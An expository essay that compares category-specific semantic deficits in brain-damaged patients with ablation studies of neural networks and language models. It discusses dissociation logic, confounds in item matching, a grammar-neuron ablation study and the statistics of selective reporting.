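# Category-specific semantic deficits after brain damage and their lessons for ablation studies of AI models

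## The patients, the models and the inference they share

A category-specific semantic deficit is a loss of knowledge after brain damage that affects one category of things much more than another. A patient may have no idea what a parrot is but still explain quite well what a briefcase is for. The loss affects semantic memory, the general knowledge of what things are and what words mean, as opposed to memory of personal events. Neuropsychologists study these deficits to learn about the healthy mind. If damage can remove knowledge of animals but spare knowledge of tools, the healthy brain may separate the two in some way. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, reason similarly in ablation studies. They disable a chosen part of a network, see which abilities suffer, and infer what the part does. Neuropsychologists have argued over this kind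 of inference since the 1980s, and many of the difficulties they found can arise in a network too.

### Four people recovering from encephalitis

In 1946 the neurologist J. M. Nielsen described one patient who had more trouble identifying objects than living things, and another with the opposite difficulty. Such early reports were mostly anecdotal. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, Warrington and Shallice (1984) measured these deficits in four patients who had survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. J.B.R. was a 23-year-old electronics student, S.B.Y. was a 48-year-old naval engineer, and K.B. and I.N.G. were housewives aged 60 and 44. All four had severe amnesia. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. nevertheless spoke fluently and did well on tests of visual perception, such as matching photographs of an object taken from usual and unusual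 angles, so poor vision is unlikely to explain their errors with pictures.

The main test used 96 coloured pictures, 48 of animals and plants and 48 of inanimate objects, with names about equally common in the two sets. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. first named or described each picture, and later defined each name when they heard it. Three judges marked the answers leniently, accepting any "reasonable evidence that the core concept is conveyed", but they gave no credit for an answer that gave only the broad category, such as S.B.Y.'s "an animal" for a duck. The percentages correct were as follows.

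| Patient | Living things, pictures | Objects, pictures | Living things, spoken names | Objects, spoken names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6 | 90 | 8 | 79 |
| S.B.Y. | 0 | 75 | 0 | 52 |

J.B.R. defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but answered "don't know" when asked about a parrot. S.B.Y. defined an umbrella as an "object used to protect you from water that comes", while he called a wasp a "bird that flies". Both men had mostly lost the knowledge that distinguishes one animal or plant from another, but J.B.R. could still give the broad category for 90 per cent of the living things he heard named, and S.B.Y. for 75 per cent.

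To test whether J.B.R. knew more than he could put into words, Warrington and Shallice had him mime suitable actions for foods and objects. He succeeded with 20 per cent of the foods and 65 per cent of the objects. K.B. and I.N.G. spoke too poorly to define words, so they heard a word and pointed to one of five pictures, where guessing would yield 20 per cent. K.B. scored 45 per cent on animals, 55 on foods and 85 on objects. I.N.G. scored 80, 85 and 97. I.N.G.'s advantage on objects is statistically reliable but not large, and its true size is hard to judge because the object score was near the maximum. The case for a category-specific deficit so far rests mainly on J.B.R., S.B.Y. and K.B.

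### The reverse pattern

Some patients understand living things better than objects, which counts against the explanation that animals and plants are simply harder and fail first under any damage. *Category Specific Access Dysphasia* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1983) described V.E.R., who after a major left-hemisphere stroke seemed unable to produce a meaningful sentence or follow the simplest spoken instruction. Matching tests, much like the pointing task that K.B. and I.N.G. later performed, showed that V.E.R. still understood foods, animals and flowers but had trouble understanding objects. *Categories of knowledge* (Warrington and McCarthy, 1987) added Y.O.T., a woman with a similarly severe language disorder who generally did worse with objects than with foods or living things. Among objects, she did worse with small ones that people handle than with large man-made ones.

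V.E.R. and Y.O.T. differed from J.B.R. and S.B.Y. in more than which category was impaired. Warrington and McCarthy thought that V.E.R. and Y.O.T. still had their knowledge of objects but had trouble reaching it, partly because their answers changed with the pace of testing. Warrington and Shallice thought that J.B.R. and S.B.Y. had lost the stored knowledge itself, because they tended to fail on the same items each time. However, the researchers could check this consistency only for objects, because scores on living things were too close to zero for the calculation. The evidence for lost storage therefore comes from the category that the patients had largely kept.

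*Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) cites a review that found at least 125 case reports of such dissociations since 1984. Most of the patients had lost knowledge of living things, and only a small minority resemble V.E.R. Herpes encephalitis caused nearly half of the living-things cases.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation. According to the sensory/functional theory, which Warrington and Shallice favoured, the brain divides knowledge by kind of feature. Losing knowledge of how things look would mostly impair knowledge of living things, because people tell them apart mainly by appearance. This might also explain why J.B.R. failed on precious stones. According to the correlated-feature account, categories differ in how many features their members share and how strongly those features occur together,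 so damage to a single undivided system can affect them unequally. According to the domain-specific hypothesis, the brain has evolved dedicated systems for a few categories, such as animals and plant foods, and damage can impair one of these and spare the rest.

All three are consistent with a patient who scores 6 per cent on one category and 90 per cent on the other. But they differ on whether the tissue the patient lost stored visual features, concepts in general, or knowledge about animals.

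### What it means to ablate part of a network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its smallest parts, called neurons or units, each multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the products, and pass on the sum after a simple transformation, such as replacing negative values with zero. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The language models behind today's chatbots represent each word or word fragment of a text as a list of numbers. They also contain attention heads, which add information from other positions in the text to each list, in proportions they compute from the text. A component is any of these parts that a researcher can disable, from one neuron to a whole layer.

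Researchers ablate a component by disabling it or replacing its output, then running the same test again. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took the idea directly from neuroscience and tried it on a network small enough to follow in detail. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 20 and 10 units, and it correctly classified 94.6 per cent of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Meyes and colleagues then removed one unit at a time, by setting all its incoming weights to zero, and recorded the accuracy for each digit.

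The results varied widely by unit. Without unit 19, overall accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points, with by far the largest drop on the digit 1. Meyes and colleagues concluded that this unit seemed to represent "features distinct to a single class". Without unit 12, accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points. Without unit 6, hardly anything changed. The case of unit 19 has the same form as that of J.B.R., in that a part is missing, one category suffers much more than the others, and the investigators infer what the part was for.

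*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explicitly compares interpretability research with cognitive science. It describes the two fields as facing much the same problem, but gives interpretability a large advantage because researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly, whereas Warrington and Shallice could study only the damage that a virus had caused.

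### From a loss to a function

The two fields share roughly the following reasoning, where X is the damaged part and A and B are two tasks.

1. Damage to X lowers performance on A and not on B. To treat this as a fact about X, one must assume that the two tests are equally hard and equally sensitive, and differ only in what they are meant to measure.
2. So A needs X, and B does not. This assumes that the damaged system is the normal system minus X, with everything else working as before.
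3. So the normal function of X is to do A. This assumes that the system consists of parts with jobs of their own, and that the task which fails without a part shows what the part's job was.
4. So other systems of the same kind also have a part that does A. This assumes that all normal systems share one design.

Neuropsychologists had reason to worry about comparing tests of unequal difficulty long before J.B.R. fell ill. In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Davies (2010) describes how Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cortex. Destroying more than about 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed a rat's memory for a complex maze. Memory for a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as half. Anyone who compared only these two tasks after a medium-sized lesion might wrongly conclude that it had destroyed a region specialized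 for complex mazes, when the deficit came from the amount of cortex lost rather than its location.

In a 1986 paper, the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza first made explicit the assumption that a damaged system is the normal system minus a part. He called it transparency. Max Coltheart, whom Davies quotes, later preferred the name subtractivity, meaning that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". This is a considerable assumption to make about patients. I.N.G. fell ill in November 1978, and Warrington and Shallice tested her in June 1982, so her brain might have changed in the more than three years between. Davies points out that a workaround does not violate the assumption, so long as it uses old parts in a new way. Even so, if a patient does well on task B by using a workaround, the good score does not show that B never needed the damaged part.

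In a network the assumption looks much safer, since the weights do not change unless someone retrains it. Meyes and colleagues retrained a larger network, built to recognise objects in photographs, after disabling up to 80 per cent of the filters (small groups of shared weights) in one layer. Most of the lost accuracy returned within a single round of training, so a researcher who tested only the retrained network might have judged those filters nearly useless. Even without retraining, an ablation gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and their errors may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the absence of X.

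The move from "A needs X" to "the function of X is A" is probably the weakest of the four. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the idea of a double dissociation in 1955, asked whether an ability depends on one brain region and no other, and whether that region serves that ability and no other. Davies keeps these two questions apart, and the two answers differed for Lashley's rats. The rats lost the ability to tell light from dark only after damage to the area striata, at the back of the brain, so that ability depended on it alone. But damage there also abolished the habit of running a maze, as did damage to any other area of equal size. A researcher who tested only brightness would not have found that the maze habit also needed the area striata.

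Networks provide equally awkward cases. When Meyes and colleagues removed unit 3, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. They supposed that training had sacrificed accuracy on a few fives to improve it on many other digits. This seems more sensible than concluding that part of the unit's job was to prevent the recognition of fives, as we would have to if we inferred its function directly from the change in scores. But nobody could have inferred their explanation from the scores alone.

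Studies of patients rely heavily on what Caramazza called universality, the assumption that people's minds share a common design. Nobody had measured what J.B.R. knew about parrots before his illness, so Warrington and Shallice had to assume that his mind had once been much like other people's to say that he had lost this knowledge. A researcher who ablates a network can test it before and after, and needs universality only to extend a conclusion to other networks. Caramazza also argued that because no two patients have identical damage, a group's average scores may describe none of them, and patients should be studied one at a time.

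In Davies's view, neuropsychologists take these steps by inference to the best explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, and a pattern of loss can at most shift support from one theory towards another. The steps are not deductions, and he doubts that neuropsychologists ever seriously thought they were.

### Kinds of dissociation

In a single dissociation, damage impairs performance on one task more than on another. Shallice (1988) distinguished three forms. In a trend dissociation, the patient does poorly on both tasks and somewhat worse on one. In a strong dissociation, both scores are below normal, but one is much lower than the other. In a classical dissociation, one score is normal and the other is far below normal. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommended relying on the strong and classical forms because they leave less room for artefacts,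 such as a difference in how demanding the two tasks are.

Researchers now tend to apply such labels with a statistical test. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* (2024) counted a dissociation as classical only if the patient failed one task and passed the other by the standard of healthy people, and the gap between the two scores was significantly larger than the gap in healthy people. By this standard, J.B.R.'s dissociation was probably strong and not classical. His 90 per cent on pictured objects seems close to normal, but Warrington and Shallice reported no healthy scores for those pictures. He had scored only 68 per cent on a set of forty line drawings, mostly of objects, which looks easier and on which they expected any average adult to score near the maximum.

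In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs mainly the first of two tasks, and another impairs mainly the second. Davies gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. K.F., after a head injury, often could not repeat even two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory of the 1960s held that everything on its way to long-term memory passes through short-term memory. H.M.'s results fit that theory, since he might have lost only the last stage, but K.F.'s were a problem for it because a failing short-term memory should have blocked long-term learning as well.

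Teuber's original definition also required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition because they wanted to learn about the parts of the mind more than their location in the brain. The condition is easy to satisfy in an ablation study, because the researcher chooses where to damage the model.

Warrington and Shallice compared V.E.R. with their own patients and concluded that the double dissociation ruled out any explanation based on general task difficulty. Many of their colleagues reasoned the same way. Others came to think that the pattern proves much less, and Chater and Ganis (1991) even argued that it implies little about the structure of the underlying system.

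### Damaged networks before large models

Part of that dispute came from experiments on neural networks. Decades before anyone ablated a large language model, psychologists built connectionist models, which are small networks trained to imitate a human ability. They damaged these networks to see whether the resulting errors resembled those of patients. Shallice and Geoffrey Hinton published such a study of acquired reading disorders in 1991. Lambon Ralph and colleagues later trained a network to link the appearance, names and descriptions of 30 invented living things and 30 invented man-made objects. They then damaged the connections of its middle layer and compared its errors with those of patients.

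The researchers who built these models started from a known pattern of loss and looked for damage that would reproduce it. They also knew what structure they had built in. Lambon Ralph and colleagues, for example, had deliberately made different kinds of living things share more features with one another than different kinds of man-made objects did. Someone who ablates a language model starts with the damage and has to work out what the resulting loss means, in a system whose internal organisation nobody designed.

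## Choosing test items that differ only in category

J.B.R.'s scores are evidence of a specific problem with animals and plants only if the pictures of them were no harder, for other reasons, than the pictures of objects. Warrington and Shallice balanced their main set for how common the names were, but things with equally common names can still differ in how hard they are to recognize. Most people handle chairs every day and seldom look closely at a wasp. Drawings of animals tend to contain more detail than drawings of objects. Animals also look more alike, since a horse, a cow and a donkey have nearly the same outline, while a chair, a hammer and a kettle do not. An injury that made all recognition worse would therefore probably affect animals first, and the loss would look category-specific.

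In the early 1990s several researchers suspected that this had happened in at least some published cases. They could check because many investigators had used the same line drawings, which Snodgrass and Vanderwart had published in 1980 with ratings of how familiar each thing was, how complex its drawing looked and how well people agreed on its name.

### Deficits that disappeared

Funnell and Sheridan (1992) tested whether category or familiarity explained why a patient at first seemed much worse with living things. If the damage had removed knowledge of living things, the patient should have done worse with a familiar animal than with an equally familiar object. If only familiarity mattered, the patient should have done equally well with both, and badly with unfamiliar things of either kind. The deficit disappeared when the living and nonliving items were equal in familiarity, word frequency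 and agreement on the name.

Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin (1992) tested a patient who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, the same illness as Warrington and Shallice's four patients. This patient also named living things less well than objects, but the difference disappeared when the researchers matched the two sets for familiarity, frequency and visual complexity at the same time.

Gaffan and Heywood (1993), in *A spurious category-specific visual agnosia for living things*, tested whether living things are harder to identify even without brain damage. They flashed line drawings to healthy people, who made more errors identifying the living things. They then trained healthy monkeys to tell the same drawings apart for a food reward, and the monkeys made many more errors among living things than among nonliving things. Monkeys do not know the names of the things in the drawings, so word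 frequency cannot explain their errors. Gaffan and Heywood concluded that living things look more alike than nonliving things do, and that general damage to vision could therefore produce an apparent deficit for living things.

The explanation that living things have similar outlines works best for patients who fail only with pictures. J.B.R. also failed when he heard the names of living things without seeing them, and similar outlines cannot easily account for that.

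Studies disagree about whether healthy people find living things harder than nonliving ones. Låg and colleagues (2006) note that several early studies, including Gaffan and Heywood's, found a disadvantage for living things. In later experiments with better-matched items, healthy people tended to name living things faster and more accurately than nonliving ones. Which category is easier for healthy people therefore depends on the items chosen, so researchers cannot safely assume it.

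### Deficits that survived

In one reply to this objection, Funnell and de Mornay Davies (1996) retested J.B.R. with items controlled for familiarity. He still did worse with living things. This result matters more than a new case would have, because Funnell had helped to raise the objection and much of the literature relied on J.B.R.

Farah, McMullen and Meyer (1991) had already tried to address this statistically in two head-injured patients who had trouble recognising what they saw. They measured visual complexity, similarity between items and several other variables, and estimated the effect of category with these held constant. Both patients were still disproportionately impaired at recognising living things. Across all the trials, one recognised 33 per cent of living things and 77 per cent of nonliving things, and the other recognised 52 and 84 per cent.

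Farah, Meyer and McMullen (1996) returned to these patients and argued that the critics had probably tested too few items to find a real difference. For example, if a patient knows 75 per cent of objects and 50 per cent of animals, and the researcher can find only 20 well-matched items of each kind, the expected difference is five items, with a standard error of about three. An ordinary significance test would then miss the deficit more often than it found it. Farah and her colleagues showed the same drawings several times, which makes each patient's scores more precise but doesn't make the drawings a better sample of animals and objects.

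Limited knowledge of a category before the brain damage might also explain a deficit, but some patients have had deficits in categories they once knew well. Michelangelo, a patient whom Sartori and Job described in 1988, had been active in the World Wildlife Fund and could recognise a great many animals until he fell ill. Another patient, a food expert and wine connoisseur, had trouble naming fruit and vegetables.

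These confounds also cannot explain patients such as V.E.R. and Y.O.T., who did worse with objects, so they account for at most the deficits for living things. This is probably the best general reply, but it is weakened by the fact that healthy people find the objects slightly harder when items are well matched. General damage might exaggerate that difference and produce an apparent deficit for nonliving things. Ruling this out requires scores from healthy people on the same items, which most case studies did not have.

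On balance, differences in familiarity between test items explain the deficits of some patients but not others. J.B.R.'s deficit is too large, and has persisted through too much retesting, for familiarity alone to be a plausible explanation.

### Where matching runs out

Researchers responded by matching items on more and more variables. Kolinsky and colleagues (2002) used 17. Each added variable rules out items that have no match in the other category, and the remaining items may no longer represent their own category. This affects nonliving things most, because researchers usually choose them to match the animals. An armadillo, for example, is too unfamiliar and intricate to match with a fork or a chair, so its match may well be a musical instrument such as an accordion. But patients who do badly with living things often do badly with musical instruments too. A nonliving set with many instruments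 could therefore hide a real deficit for living things, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the deficit was an artefact of poor matching.

Matching is also never complete, because someone can always name another variable. Adorni and Proverbio (2009), in *New insights into name category-related effects*, compared 50 animal names with 50 plant names that did not differ significantly in length, frequency, familiarity or imageability (how easily people can picture the thing). Healthy volunteers decided whether each string of letters was a real word, and they were more accurate with the animal names. The researchers then had to ask whether this was because people learn animal names at a younger age.

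Even the matched variables were not quite equal. On the imageability scale, where 5 meant very hard to imagine, the plants averaged 4.15 and the animals 3.97. This difference of about a third of a standard deviation made the plants harder, and the result went in the same direction. A non-significant difference between two sets of 50 words does not show that the sets are equal. It is better to report the size of the remaining differences and which category they favour.

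### The same problem in a language model

Test items can be easy or hard for a language model for reasons unrelated to their category. One such reason is word frequency, the closest counterpart to a person's familiarity with an object. Suppose a model answers questions about tools and animals correctly, but scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one on tools and only 1 point above it on animals, because tools came up more often in its training text. An ablation that lowers every margin by 2 points would leave all the tool answers right and make all the animal answers wrong, even though the ablated component contributed equally to both categories.

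The number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model's input is divided, also matters. A rare name often takes several tokens, which the model must combine before it can use the name, partly through attention heads that carry information from one position to another. If most of the animal names in a test have three tokens and most of the tool names have one, ablating such a head might impair answers about animals but barely affect answers about tools. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the head is specialized for animals.

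Using different prompt formats for the two categories can create a false category effect. If the animal items are yes-or-no questions and the tool items are sentences to complete, an ablation that impairs question answering will look like a loss of knowledge about animals.

The answer tokens need the same care. If "yes" is the right answer to 80 per cent of the animal questions and 20 per cent of the tool questions, an ablation that makes the model answer "no" to everything will produce scores of 20 per cent on animals and 80 per cent on tools. This looks like a strong dissociation, even though the model no longer uses its knowledge of either category. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in each category, both scores would be 50 per cent.

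Closeness to the training data is the hardest of these to control because it depends on the whole sentence, not just its words. A sentence made of common words can still be unlike anything in the training data. As a rough measure, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to sentences in each category before ablating anything. But if the two categories differ by definition in how natural their sentences are, no choice of sentences will make them equally close to the training data.

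### Natural and unnatural grammars

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) ran into this difficulty in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether language models use separate components for the kind of grammar found in human languages. This grammar is hierarchical, meaning its rules apply to phrases, such as "the woman", that fit inside larger phrases. In a linear grammar, which linguists think no human language could have, the rules depend only on word position. One such rule makes "doesn't" the fifth word, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct.

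The researchers wrote three grammars of each kind in each of English, Italian and Japanese, 18 in all, and tested six openly available models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. For each grammar they made 1,106 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. They usually broke a rule by swapping the last two words or moving the inserted word to the end. The model read an instruction and ten labelled examples, five correct and five incorrect, and then answered "Yes" or "No" to a new sentence. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

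This design removes several of the confounds just described. The two kinds of grammar share most of their vocabulary, the prompts have the same form, and the labelled examples favour neither answer. The researchers scored "Yes" and "No" with a leading space, which are different tokens from the same words without one.

To find the neurons that mattered for each grammar, they took a sentence *t* and its partner *t′*, which has the opposite answer. They defined *m* as the model's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one. The effect of a neuron *z* is then the change in *m* when *z* takes the value it would have had on *t′* while everything else still starts from *t*:

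IE = *m*(*t* | *z* set to its value on *t′*) − *m*(*t*)

A large positive effect means that changing the neuron alone pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Measuring the effect directly takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, so they estimated it by multiplying the change in the neuron's value by the slope of *m* with respect to that value. The estimate takes three passes through the model for all neurons together. They kept the top 1 per cent of neurons for each grammar.

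The top neurons for two hierarchical grammars overlapped significantly more than those for a hierarchical grammar and a linear one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then ablated three sets of neurons by replacing each neuron's activity with its average. One set combined the top neurons from all the hierarchical grammars, another came from the linear grammars, and the third was chosen at random. All three sets had the same number of neurons in each layer.

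Ablating the hierarchical set reduced accuracy on hierarchical grammars significantly more than ablating the linear set did, in all three languages. Accuracy on linear grammars fell by similar amounts whichever of the two sets the researchers removed, with no significant difference in any language. In English, ablating the hierarchical neurons reduced accuracy on linear grammars significantly more than ablating random neurons did. So the result is a single dissociation, and "disjoint" in the title seems too strong. Two of the six models did not show the selective pattern, and it only sometimes extended to Japanese.

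The two kinds of task also differed greatly in difficulty before any ablation. The table gives the largest model's percentage accuracy for English and a later test with invented words.

| Grammar | English words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: simple statement | 96 | 70 |
| Hierarchical: subordinate clause | 98 | 61 |
| Hierarchical: passive | 96 | 89 |
| Linear: "doesn't" in fifth position | 81 | 70 |
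| Linear: reversed word order | 61 | 59 |
| Linear: question word in fifth position | 62 | 55 |

A model that starts at 61 per cent accuracy can lose only 11 points before it falls to chance, while one that starts at 96 per cent can lose 46. This alone makes a larger loss on the hierarchical grammars likely, but it does not explain why ablating the hierarchical neurons caused more of that loss than ablating the linear ones.

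Familiarity might explain the difference between the hierarchical and linear neurons. A model has read many English sentences with ordinary word order and very few with "doesn't" before a noun. In the hierarchical task, the sentence that follows the rule is also the normal one, so the model can answer from what it already knows about English. In the linear task, both sentences are bad English, and the model has to work out a new rule from ten examples. Its knowledge of English may even favor the wrong answer. The reversed form of "a woman reads a chapter" is "chapter a reads woman a", and swapping the last two words to break the rule gives "chapter a reads a woman", which is closer to normal English than the correct answer. The hierarchical neurons may therefore respond to familiar English, and the linear ones may help the model learn an odd rule from examples.

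Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledged that their first results were confounded in this way, so they replaced the English words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". They argued that if the hierarchical neurons responded only to language resembling the training text, ablating them should not affect sentences made of meaningless words. However, removing the neurons they had found with ordinary English lowered accuracy on the hierarchical nonsense sentences significantly more than removing either the linear or the random set did. They concluded that these neurons are sensitive mainly to structure, and only slightly to meaning or familiarity.

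The test does count against one version of the familiarity explanation. These neurons cannot merely store facts about which nouns go with which verbs, since no model has read about wugs and snorfles in this combination. But the sentences keep "a", "the", "is", "by" and "that", some English word endings and English word order. The incorrect version, "a wug ungos snorfle the", ends in "the", which English sentences almost never do. A model familiar with how "the" is used could detect this error without representing any hierarchy. Familiar grammar therefore remains a confound, and it was a more serious one than the familiar vocabulary that the invented words remove.

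Some of the other results fit either explanation. The selective pattern was weaker in Japanese, which makes up less of the training text, and in smaller models. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Neurons that responded to familiar patterns should show the same trend, because a larger model trained on more text has learned more of these patterns. They also concede, in a footnote about accuracy before ablation, that a model might do worse on linear grammars because the task and its sentences are improbable, even if it used the same mechanism to judge both kinds of grammar.

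### Matching, regression or crossing

Researchers can match the items across categories, correct for differences afterwards by regression, or vary difficulty independently of category, as Funnell and Sheridan did with familiarity. Matching is the easiest to understand and check, since readers can compare the two lists. It is also more practical with models than with patients, who tire after a few hundred pictures. A researcher can put many thousands of questions to a model and discard most of them.

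Researchers can match a model's test items directly on difficulty, by choosing items on which the intact model scores the right answer above the alternatives by the same margin. Nobody could do this for J.B.R., because his knowledge before his illness is unknown. The matched items may still be unrepresentative. If a model does much better on tools than on animals, the matched set will consist of the tools it does worst on and the animals it does best on.

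Regression keeps all the items and estimates how much category matters once the other variables have had their say. For an ablation, one might fit

change in lead = *a* + *b* × category + *c* × log frequency + *d* × number of tokens + error

and ask whether *b* differs from zero. The answer depends on which variables go in. Marques, Raposo and Almeida reanalysed the two patients from the 1991 study by Farah and her colleagues, using other measures of how pictures differ in structure. One of these reflected how varied the pictures of a single thing are and how far the outlines of different things overlap. When they entered the structural measures together with familiarity and the living/nonliving distinction, only this one still predicted the patients' performance significantly. Farah and her colleagues had found that category mattered in the same patients. Both analyses may be correct as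 arithmetic. When category and picture structure go together so closely, the data can hardly separate them, and small choices decide which one gets the credit.

Crossing avoids much of this by making the variables independent from the start. The researcher assembles familiar animals, unfamiliar animals, familiar tools and unfamiliar tools. General damage should mainly impair the unfamiliar items in both categories, while damage to knowledge of animals should impair both familiar and unfamiliar animals. Crossing also shows whether a category effect appears only among difficult items, which a single matched comparison would miss. However, some combinations are rare, and crossing controls only the variables the researcher thought to cross. It still seems the best starting point for most ablation studies, with regression to adjust for any remaining differences within the groups.

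The grammar study lacks one of the four combinations. Rare but correct constructions could serve as unfamiliar hierarchical sentences, but there are no familiar linear sentences, because nobody writes that way. Researchers would have to train a model on linear sentences to make them familiar. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial languages with unnatural rules and found that the models learned them less easily than natural ones. Ablating such a model would show whether "hierarchical" neurons still appear when the linear sentences are the familiar ones, though researchers would first have to train it until it handled both kinds of sentence equally well.

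## Choosing which cases or components to report

Well-matched test items help to show that a patient's deficit is real, but not how the patient was chosen for the study. If investigators see many patients and write up only those with striking scores, the published cases are a poor guide to what brain damage usually does. The problem is worse with networks, because a researcher can ablate thousands of components in turn and report only two.

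### Patients whom someone had noticed

Warrington and Shallice wrote that clinical observation had already suggested the pattern in all four of their patients. J.B.R., for example, had seemed to find animals harder than objects during his routine assessment. The researchers then ran experiments to measure a difference they expected to find. This is a sensible way to study a rare disorder, and the formal tests would probably have exposed a mistaken first impression.

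The selection matters more for judging how typical these patients are. Nobody knows how many people with similar damage do equally badly with animals and man-made objects, because few investigators would write up such a patient and few journals would accept the paper. The 125 or more case reports since 1984 therefore can't be used to estimate how common category-specific deficits are among people with such damage. The early reports may also have influenced the later ones, since a doctor who has read about J.B.R. is more likely to show pictures of animals to the next patient with encephalitis.

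Warrington and Shallice used an unselected group for one comparison. They gave J.B.R. and S.B.Y. a test of 30 concrete and 30 abstract words, which they had also given to a consecutive series of 45 patients with left-hemisphere damage. A consecutive series includes every eligible patient in order of arrival, whatever their scores. These patients made an average of 1.6 errors on the concrete words and 7.6 on the abstract ones. S.B.Y. made 15 errors on the concrete words and 11 on the abstract ones. From his scores alone, he would seem only slightly worse with concrete words, but comparing him with the series shows that he was close to the other patients on abstract words and far worse on concrete ones. No such series took the test of living things and objects.

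### One network damaged 1,065 times

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, simulated what happens when an investigator can pick from many cases. They trained a network to turn the sound of an English noun into its plural, or the sound of a verb into its past tense. Some researchers thought the mind handles regular forms, such as "houses", separately from irregular ones, such as "mice", partly because some patients do worse with one kind and some with the other. The network used a single hidden layer of 200 units for all the words, with no separate parts built in for regular and irregular forms.

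The intact network was right on 99 per cent of regular nouns, 97 per cent of regular verbs, 90 per cent of irregular verbs and 77 per cent of irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett then made 1,065 damaged copies of it, each missing a different random 3 per cent of its connections. They expressed each copy's score as a percentage of the intact network's score on the same kind of word.

Although every lesion was equally severe, the scores varied widely. Most fell in the middle of a skewed bell curve, but some lesions barely affected regular verbs and badly impaired irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Anyone who saw only one lesion of each kind would see a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett easily found such pairs in every comparison between kinds of word except regular against irregular verbs, where few lesions spared irregular verbs much more than regular ones.

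They compared this to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward, where most patients with head injuries have no interesting collection of symptoms. The cases that journals publish show how things *can* go wrong, which may be quite different from how they usually go wrong.

Part of the spread comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The intact network got only 20 of them right, so each was worth 5 percentage points. If each noun had an independent 60 per cent chance of surviving a lesion, about 95 per cent of the scores would fall between 38 and 82 per cent. However, small numbers cannot explain the pairs that Juola and Plunkett found between regular nouns and regular verbs, since the training set contained 2,254 regular nouns and over 800 regular verbs.

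The network was also a selected case, because Juola and Plunkett lesioned it at the stage of training when its overall performance was worst. They expected damage to produce the most interesting errors then. They showed the dissociations in scatter plots without counting them, so it is hard to judge how often one as large as J.B.R.'s would occur. The simulation shows that extreme cases can arise by chance in an undivided system, but not that J.B.R. was one of them.

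Herpes encephalitis caused nearly half of the reported deficits for living things, which counts against that idea. If these deficits were only the tail of a random spread, there would be no obvious reason for one illness to cause so many of them. Selective testing might explain some of the association, but probably not all of it.

### Single cases and case series

Juola and Plunkett took their result as a reason to rely less on studies of individual patients.

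Their argument is strongest where a theory depends on how damage usually affects people, and weaker where a single patient can refute the theory. For example, the leading memory theory of the 1960s implied that nobody could have K.F.'s pattern, so it did not matter how unusual K.F. was or how investigators had found him.

Single-case studies have practical advantages too. An investigator can test one willing patient for months, and Caramazza's objection to group averages still holds. Rare disorders are also easy to miss in an unselected group. If one patient in 200 has a certain deficit, there is a 78 per cent chance that a series of 50 patients will include no one with it.

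Researchers can run a case series without averaging scores. They can decide in advance whom to include, give everyone the same tests and report each person's scores separately. This keeps the individual patterns that Caramazza wanted to preserve, and it also shows how much a striking patient differs from the rest. Testing many patients means testing each one less thoroughly, but the approach has hardly any drawback for networks, since a researcher can ablate every component and publish all the scores.

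### A thousand components with no preference

Publishing all the scores matters because a large screen will produce striking results by chance. Suppose a researcher has 200 questions about animals and 200 about tools, all of which the intact model answers correctly. The model has 1,000 components, and ablating any of them gives each question a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, whatever its category. The difference score is the loss on animals minus the loss on tools, and its standard error is

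√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

A difference above 9 points is therefore more than three standard errors from zero. The chance of a difference this large in a given direction is about 0.135 per cent, so among 1,000 components we should expect 1.35 that seem to favour animals and 1.35 that seem to favour tools. If the components' errors are independent, the researcher has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one of each. If the researcher reported only those two, they would look like a double dissociation with strong statistical support.

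Running the test again will not expose the mistake, because a model without random sampling gives the same answers to the same questions every time. The difference arose by chance from which questions the researcher happened to write.

The remedy is to set aside a second set of questions before the screen begins. The researcher picks candidates with the first set and measures them with the second. On the second set, a component with no preference has an expected difference of zero, and only about one in 740 such candidates will again exceed 9 points in the same direction.

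Held-out questions also correct overestimates of real effects. A component with a true difference of 6 points has a 16 per cent chance of passing the 9-point threshold. When it does pass, its measured difference averages about 10.6 points, because it passes only if chance error adds at least 3 points. On held-out questions its measured difference averages 6 points, which is the figure to report.

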